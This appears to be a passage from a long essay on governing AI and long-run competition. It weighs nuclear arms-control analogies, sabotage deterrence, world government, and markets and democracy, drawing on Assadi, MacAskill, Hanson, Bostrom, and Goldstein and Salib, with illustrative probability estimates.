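Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to make and inspectors can count them, which is the best argument for treating AI as an arms control problem. But a trained model is software. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) fits on a one-terabyte drive if each parameter takes up one byte. Inspectors who count warheads carefully will notice if one is stolen, but they can't detect a copied model by counting, because the original is still there.

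Someone who steals a large model by copying it still needs many chips to run it for millions of users or to train its successor. Chip controls could therefore slow a thief down even if they could not get the model back. They would help least against someone who needed to run only a few copies, such as a small group planning a cyberattack.

Private profit is a bigger difference between AI and nuclear weapons. Hydrogen bombs have no commercial market, so a government that limits its warheads gives up little except military strength. Limiting AI also means giving up medical research, tax revenue and some of the income of the country's companies, which can lobby against the limit. Nuclear reactors are a closer comparison because they are both useful and dangerous, but the Baruch Plan failed even before anyone was making money from them.

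Some writers borrow deterrence, rather than treaties, from the nuclear age. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a world in which states deter each other from seeking sole control of superintelligence by threatening to sabotage such projects. Each state would know that if it tried, its rivals would launch a cyberattack on its data centres, then a physical attack if that failed. This approach is attractive because it doesn't require a treaty or trust.

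But nuclear retaliation still works after the other side has struck, whereas sabotage must come before the rival finishes its project. Like Fearon's gunslingers, a state that feared it was running out of time would have reason to attack early, perhaps on poor evidence. The threat of sabotage would also give every state a reason to hide its best project underground or spread it across many sites, which would make it harder to see whether anyone was racing.

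Inspection reduces that danger only if rivals can tolerate it. An American company that fears losing trade secrets is already reluctant to give an evaluator it chose itself the same access as an employee. The Chinese and American governments would have to allow inspectors from each other, or from a body both trusted, into laboratories they consider vital to their security. Methods that let an evaluator check a training run without learning how it works would help with both problems, and companies could start using them before any government agrees to a limit.

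## What could end unchosen competition, and at what cost

Assadi describes two ways, besides treaties between rivals, to stop competition from deciding the long-run future. A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that almost nobody wants to spread. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each group could ignore its competitors and live as it liked. He finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future without a world government, strong coordination between several powers, or a strong defensive advantage.

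If an evolutionary future is certain when all three are missing, its probability can't be lower than the probability that all three are missing. This gives a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, if there is no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, if there is neither)

Assadi gives no figures of his own, so the ones below are only illustrative. They put the three probabilities at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5.

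| What happens | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A world government forms | 1 − 0.7 | 0.30 |
| No world government, but strong coordination | 0.7 × 0.4 | 0.28 |
| Neither, but a strong defensive advantage | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.21 |
| None of the three | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.21 |

The bound is therefore 0.21. The true figure could be much higher, because a world government might do nothing about competition, or collapse. If each safeguard failed in a quarter of the cases where it existed, the probability would rise to about 0.41. These figures also assume that humanity survives and keeps control of AI. If there is a 10% chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first, the bound falls to about 0.19.

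The second and third probabilities are conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed. Whatever prevents a world government, such as deep mistrust between great powers, will probably make treaties harder too. Raising the second probability from 0.6 to 0.8 for this reason would give a bound of 0.28. Getting the bound below 1% would require giving each safeguard about a 79% chance of existing even when the ones before it had failed.

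### Whether there is another way out

Under the strategy-stealing assumption, people with any values could copy the best strategy for gaining power, so competition would leave their shares of power unchanged. But they would have to keep copying it for as long as the competition lasted. They could stop and enjoy what they had only when nobody could take it away, which requires one of Assadi's conditions, so the assumption doesn't provide a fourth way to end competition.

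A more serious problem is that the calculation treats each of his conditions as present or absent, when they come in degrees. Suppose a treaty bans only the few most dangerous practices, and defence is somewhat easier than attack. Neither would be enough alone, but together they might slow selection so much that people kept most of what they valued. If competition decided the future in only 80% of the cases where all three conditions were missing, 0.21 would fall to about 0.17. The categories also overlap. Assadi is not sure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation in the 1780s, and a similar world union would be just as hard to classify.

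An escape might also be temporary. Earth may remain habitable for about a billion years, and a world government that lasted a million years would cover only about a thousandth of that time. Assadi credits the researcher Lukas Finnveden with the point that the problem would return whenever civilisations from different planets met.

### World government by consent or conquest

Assadi defines a world government as a body with a monopoly on legitimate force wherever people live, including in space. The largest human groups have grown from bands of relatives to states with over a billion people. This is some reason to expect the trend to continue, but several powers have always competed at the top.

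National elites might give up power gradually. Hanson thinks they are already merging into a single global elite, and Assadi notes that very different countries regulate human cloning in similar ways. The cloning example is weak evidence, since a government gives up little by banning human cloning. A new ideology might achieve more than existing institutions. Someone in the year 600 wondering which state would rule the Middle East and North Africa would have compared the Byzantine and Persian empires and missed the rise of Islam.

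Conquest could follow if one economy suddenly outgrew the rest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take China or the United States from 15% to, say, 95%. But Britain's output grew only about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's. The same relative growth would take a country from 15% to about 76%, and reaching 95% would require more than hundredfold growth. Even a country with 95% of world output might not be able to conquer the others. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, yet its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul make it very dangerous to attack.

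Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes a faster route. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people. Whoever built it first would decide whose instructions it followed. If the AGI then improved itself very quickly, its owners might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army and disarm every other power without bloodshed. They would then in effect be a world government, even if nobody had set out to create one.

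MacAskill and Hadshar hold their recommendations weakly and call the note work in progress. They prefer a coalition of democracies to a private company or a single government, because the coalition could resist any member that turned authoritarian. Its rules would expire after some years, so that people could design better ones with AI's help. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, because otherwise a country could seize power by creating millions of digital citizens.

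They don't think including every country would add much. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens multiplies the number of people by 10⁸, while then including everyone multiplies it by less than a hundred. This fits the earlier calculation that 10,000 randomly chosen people would almost certainly include someone with the correct moral view. But a few countries are not a random sample of humanity. People elsewhere would also have a more immediate complaint, that a body in which they had no vote could overrule them.

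Forethought therefore wants the coalition to share the benefits with outsiders and credibly assure them that it will respect their sovereignty. Otherwise, outsiders might steal the model or bomb the coalition's data centres. But like Fearon's rising power, the coalition would have difficulty making its promises credible, because once it could disarm everyone else, nobody could punish it for breaking them. Outsiders would have good reason to demand some control before then, which MacAskill and Hadshar are reluctant to give to authoritarian governments.

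*A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (MacAskill 2026, *Idea*; published by Forethought) proposes defining a threshold for dangerously rapid AI progress and having experts confirm when AI crosses it. The United States would then pause frontier development for a month and call a convention of nations. By comparison, the delegates in Philadelphia in 1787 took almost four months to write a constitution for one country, though MacAskill hopes that advanced AI would help people deliberate. The United States would also have to keep its promise to pause when it might gain the most by breaking it.

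### What a world government could do with its power

Bostrom argues that only a singleton could control evolution for long. He rejects simply preventing ruthless kinds of mind from arising, because learning and new combinations of abilities would keep producing them. Some people alive today would also gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. Preventing every such change might require a completely static society.

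He would rather change which minds succeed. Suppose that minds that only work increase their wealth by 5% a year, while minds that also make time for art and friendship manage 3%. An annual tax of about 2% on the wealth of the first group would keep the two groups' shares roughly constant. The minds that only work could still do useful jobs, so there would be no need to eliminate them. A single country that tried this would grow more slowly than its neighbours, but a singleton could do it without being overtaken because it has no outside competitors.

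A singleton could be a state, a stable alliance of powers, or even a moral code that people everywhere enforced. It need not interfere much with ordinary life. Bostrom suggests that it could postpone settling distant stars until it was able to ensure that colonists and their descendants would keep its basic laws.

He also concedes that a singleton could become a permanent global tyranny. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that rulers of the whole world could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Their subjects would have no freer country to compare with their own. Past tyrannies have had to replace rulers who died, but a ruler who did not age would not need a successor. AI systems could preserve the regime's values exactly, and if those values began to drift, someone could restore an earlier copy.

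The same tools could preserve an honest mistake. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond existential risk* that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in, and that preventing extinction is therefore not the only way to influence the long-run future.

Hanson worries that a world government would decay. Organisms, laws, software and companies all seem to decay with age, and a government without competitors would have less pressure to keep working well. It might also forbid people to settle other star systems. He once took some comfort in the thought that governments of the present kind seem too incompetent to manage a whole world for long. But he also invented futarchy, a system in which people choose goals and use betting markets to predict which policies will achieve them. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he admits that if futarchy works as well as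 he hopes, people will want much more government.

*Beware Competent World Govt* describes the case that now worries Robin Hanson most. A world futarchy with the goal of surviving and keeping its residents happy might be very good at preventing rivals from arising, while its culture drifted and its comfortable population dwindled to nothing. The opposite danger is a government that decays. If it decayed quickly, it would not lock anything in for long, but it might remain strong enough to suppress rivals long after it had stopped doing anything else well.

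Suppose, using the illustrative figures, that campaigners could raise the chance of a world government from 30% to 35%. The bound would fall only from 0.21 to 0.195, because in most cases strong coordination or defence would have prevented an evolutionary future anyway. If 30% of world governments became permanent tyrannies, the same campaign would raise the chance of tyranny by 1.5 percentage points, as much as it lowered the bound. Anyone who thinks tyranny is worse than an evolutionary future should want a larger reduction in the bound for that added risk. Assadi thinks that promoting coordination between states may be more promising than promoting a world government.

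Wealth might make such coordination easier. Assadi cites Ben Garfinkel, who argues that rich neighbours have more to steal from each other but care less about each extra dollar, and that the second effect is stronger. This depends on how humans today feel about money, so wealth would not make rivals less likely to fight if they wanted as many galaxies as possible.

### Safety through distance

Some hunter-gatherers escaped the spread of farming because farmers couldn't reach them. Assadi's example is the Andamanese, who live on islands in the Indian Ocean. Until ships improved, the sea gave them something like a perfect defence, and they didn't have to fight or negotiate for it. But they couldn't control how long it lasted. British settlement in the nineteenth century brought diseases that killed most of the Great Andamanese. The people of North Sentinel Island still live by hunting and gathering,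 but their isolation now depends partly on the Indian state leaving them alone and forbidding outsiders by law to approach.

The expansion of the universe could provide a more lasting defence. In tens of billions of years, it will carry groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing can travel between them. A civilisation could then do as it liked without fear of civilisations in other groups.

A group that hoped to become safe from competition would have to keep competing until it was, and anything it spent on its own values in the meantime could reduce its influence. Suppose that two groups begin with equal wealth, and the first spends an extra 0.1% of its wealth each year on art that does nothing for its growth. If the second invests that share instead and grows 0.1 percentage points a year faster, the first will own less than 0.005% of the total after 10,000 years. Until they were safe,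 people might therefore have to give up nearly everything they were competing for, and trust that their descendants would still want it.

Distance between groups of galaxies would not end competition within each group. Ours contains the Milky Way, Andromeda and dozens of smaller galaxies, and its inhabitants could still fight over these galaxies unless they had a government, a treaty or strong defences of their own. Similarly, the Andamanese were isolated by sea but had rivals on their own islands. Strong defences would also protect cruel societies, so outsiders could not free a population of digital minds suffering inside one.

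### Markets and democracy forever

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that people who worry about the long-run future think too much about ideal outcomes and too little about institutions. They would govern even an interstellar civilisation with markets and democracy. They say Marx saw real dangers in industrial capitalism, including falling wages and concentrated wealth, but wrongly concluded that only a new system could deal with them. Instead, wages rose and voters created the welfare state. Nobody could have planned the resulting economy, in which the descendants of coal miners might work as ultrasound technicians.

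Goldstein and Salib's case for markets starts with information. A planner with a powerful computer could process far more data than the Soviet Union could, but much of what matters is knowledge people can't put into words. They reveal it when they choose between goods at different prices. Goldstein and Salib are also less worried than MacAskill that whoever first claims resources in space will keep them forever. Rockefeller's Standard Oil once dominated its industry, but the American government broke it up, and neither it nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today.

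They also answer the argument that two groups with linear values have nothing to trade. One civilisation might specialise in spacecraft engines and another in turning matter into computers. Galaxies slip out of reach every year, so by trading technology both could settle more of them than either could have alone. This is a good reply, but the two groups would still need a way to divide the extra galaxies.

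Goldstein and Salib favor democracy partly because it corrects errors. Voters can remove a government when they notice that things are going badly, even if they don't know which policy is best, and the losers accept defeat because they may win next time. Democracy can also solve a commitment problem within a country. Goldstein and Salib use a model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which the rich promise to share their wealth when revolution threatens, but the poor expect them to stop once the danger passes. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible because the rich can't easily take the vote away.

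Goldstein and Salib think democracy would also prevent much of the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Governments funded by oil can ignore their people because they own the oil and need few citizens to extract it. If citizens owned the AI systems, governments would depend on taxes from those citizens. If one company owned all the AI systems, voters could tax it heavily or take it over. This works only while elections still decide who governs, and a leader whose police and soldiers were machines might stop holding elections.

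They accept that democracy would need new rules, because if every AI system could vote, whoever bought the most computers could control an election. They suggest capping AI systems' total share of the vote, or denying the vote to systems that merely do what their owners want.

They are suspicious of two more ambitious plans. MacAskill describes one in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A viatopia is an intermediate state of society on course for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. He lists wealth, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and the freedom to change direction among its features. More formally, a viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future.

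Goldstein and Salib worry about what someone might do to cross that threshold. Suppose a small, well-meaning group could seize power with a 20% chance of creating a society worth 50% of the maximum, and failure would be worth nothing. Keeping markets and democracy would certainly produce a society worth 45% of the maximum. The coup is worth only 10% on average, but it is the only way to reach the threshold. The example is a fair warning against making the threshold a goal in itself. It doesn't show that MacAskill would recommend the coup, because defining a good halfway point doesn't commit anyone to maximising the chance of reaching it.

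Goldstein and Salib object that the long reflection would require someone to stop economic growth, perhaps by banning space settlement or AI development. An economy that grows by 3% a year becomes more than 350 times as large in two centuries, and people would have to finish reflecting before a change that large. Ord's narrower proposal would allow much of this growth and delay only radical steps, but enforcing even that could require governments to overrule people who wanted to go ahead. Goldstein and Salib also ask what would happen if an AI did the reflecting in an hour and reached conclusions that people found bizarre. A liberal society would let the AI argue for its conclusions but might well ignore them.

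### Whether this works between states

Goldstein and Salib say little about competition between states, and their best examples depend on a government above the competitors. The United States could break up Standard Oil because the company was subject to American law, but no government has that power over the United States or China. The liberal institutions that made industrial capitalism more humane did not stop industrial states from fighting two world wars.

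Better democracy might not stop a race. In the payoff table for two rival powers, each does better by racing whatever the other does. A government that held back while its rival raced would leave its voters worse off, and they could reasonably remove it. If both electorates acted this way, each would be correcting what looked like its own government's error, but both countries would end up worse off than if they had held back together. Voters can also correct only the errors they notice in time, and a country that loses a race for decisive military power may not get another election.

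Liberal states have some advantages in dealing with one another. Democracies have rarely fought each other, and open debate makes it harder for a government to break a treaty in secret. But this helps less when one rival is not a democracy. In Goldstein and Salib's picture of the far future, large regions of space have agreed to basic constitutional rules that keep the peace between them. Those rules would be a form of strong coordination, or a loose world government. Markets and democracy could make good use of such an order once it existed, but Goldstein and Salib don't explain how rivals would create it.

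### Whether an unchosen future need be bad

Goldstein and Salib measure success largely by how well people's preferences are satisfied, so they think markets could do a lot of good even if everyone were selfish or values never improved. They admit this is less reassuring if a good life requires particular things, such as friendship or art. For example, competition might produce workers who wanted nothing but work, and a market would satisfy their preferences very cheaply.

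Hanson describes something close to this in *The Age of Em* (2016). Competition fills the world with digital copies of a few very productive people, and the copies work long hours for little more than the cost of running them. He still expects most of them to find their lives worth living. If a trillion copies each had a life a tenth as good as a good life today, they would have as much total wellbeing as 100 billion people living well. Someone who wants the largest total would prefer that world to ours, but someone who cares about the average would not.

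Bostrom doubts that competition would preserve even this much, since the most efficient workers might be joyless or have no experiences at all. He also denies that whoever wins must deserve the world's resources. A plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody would call that a good result.

Hanson and Bostrom disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Hanson asks whether the lives would be worth living, while Bostrom asks what else the same resources could have supported. By Bostrom's standard, a future could be better than the present and still count as value erosion. Bostrom also fears that selection will remove what makes life good, whereas Hanson fears that a world with too little competition will drift into decline with nothing to correct it.

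Farming gives each of them some support. The unchosen shift to farming harmed early farmers, yet most people today are literate and live long lives, which is hard to imagine without farming. But these gains took about ten thousand years, and most of them came in the last two or three centuries, which Hanson himself regards as unusually free from competitive pressure.
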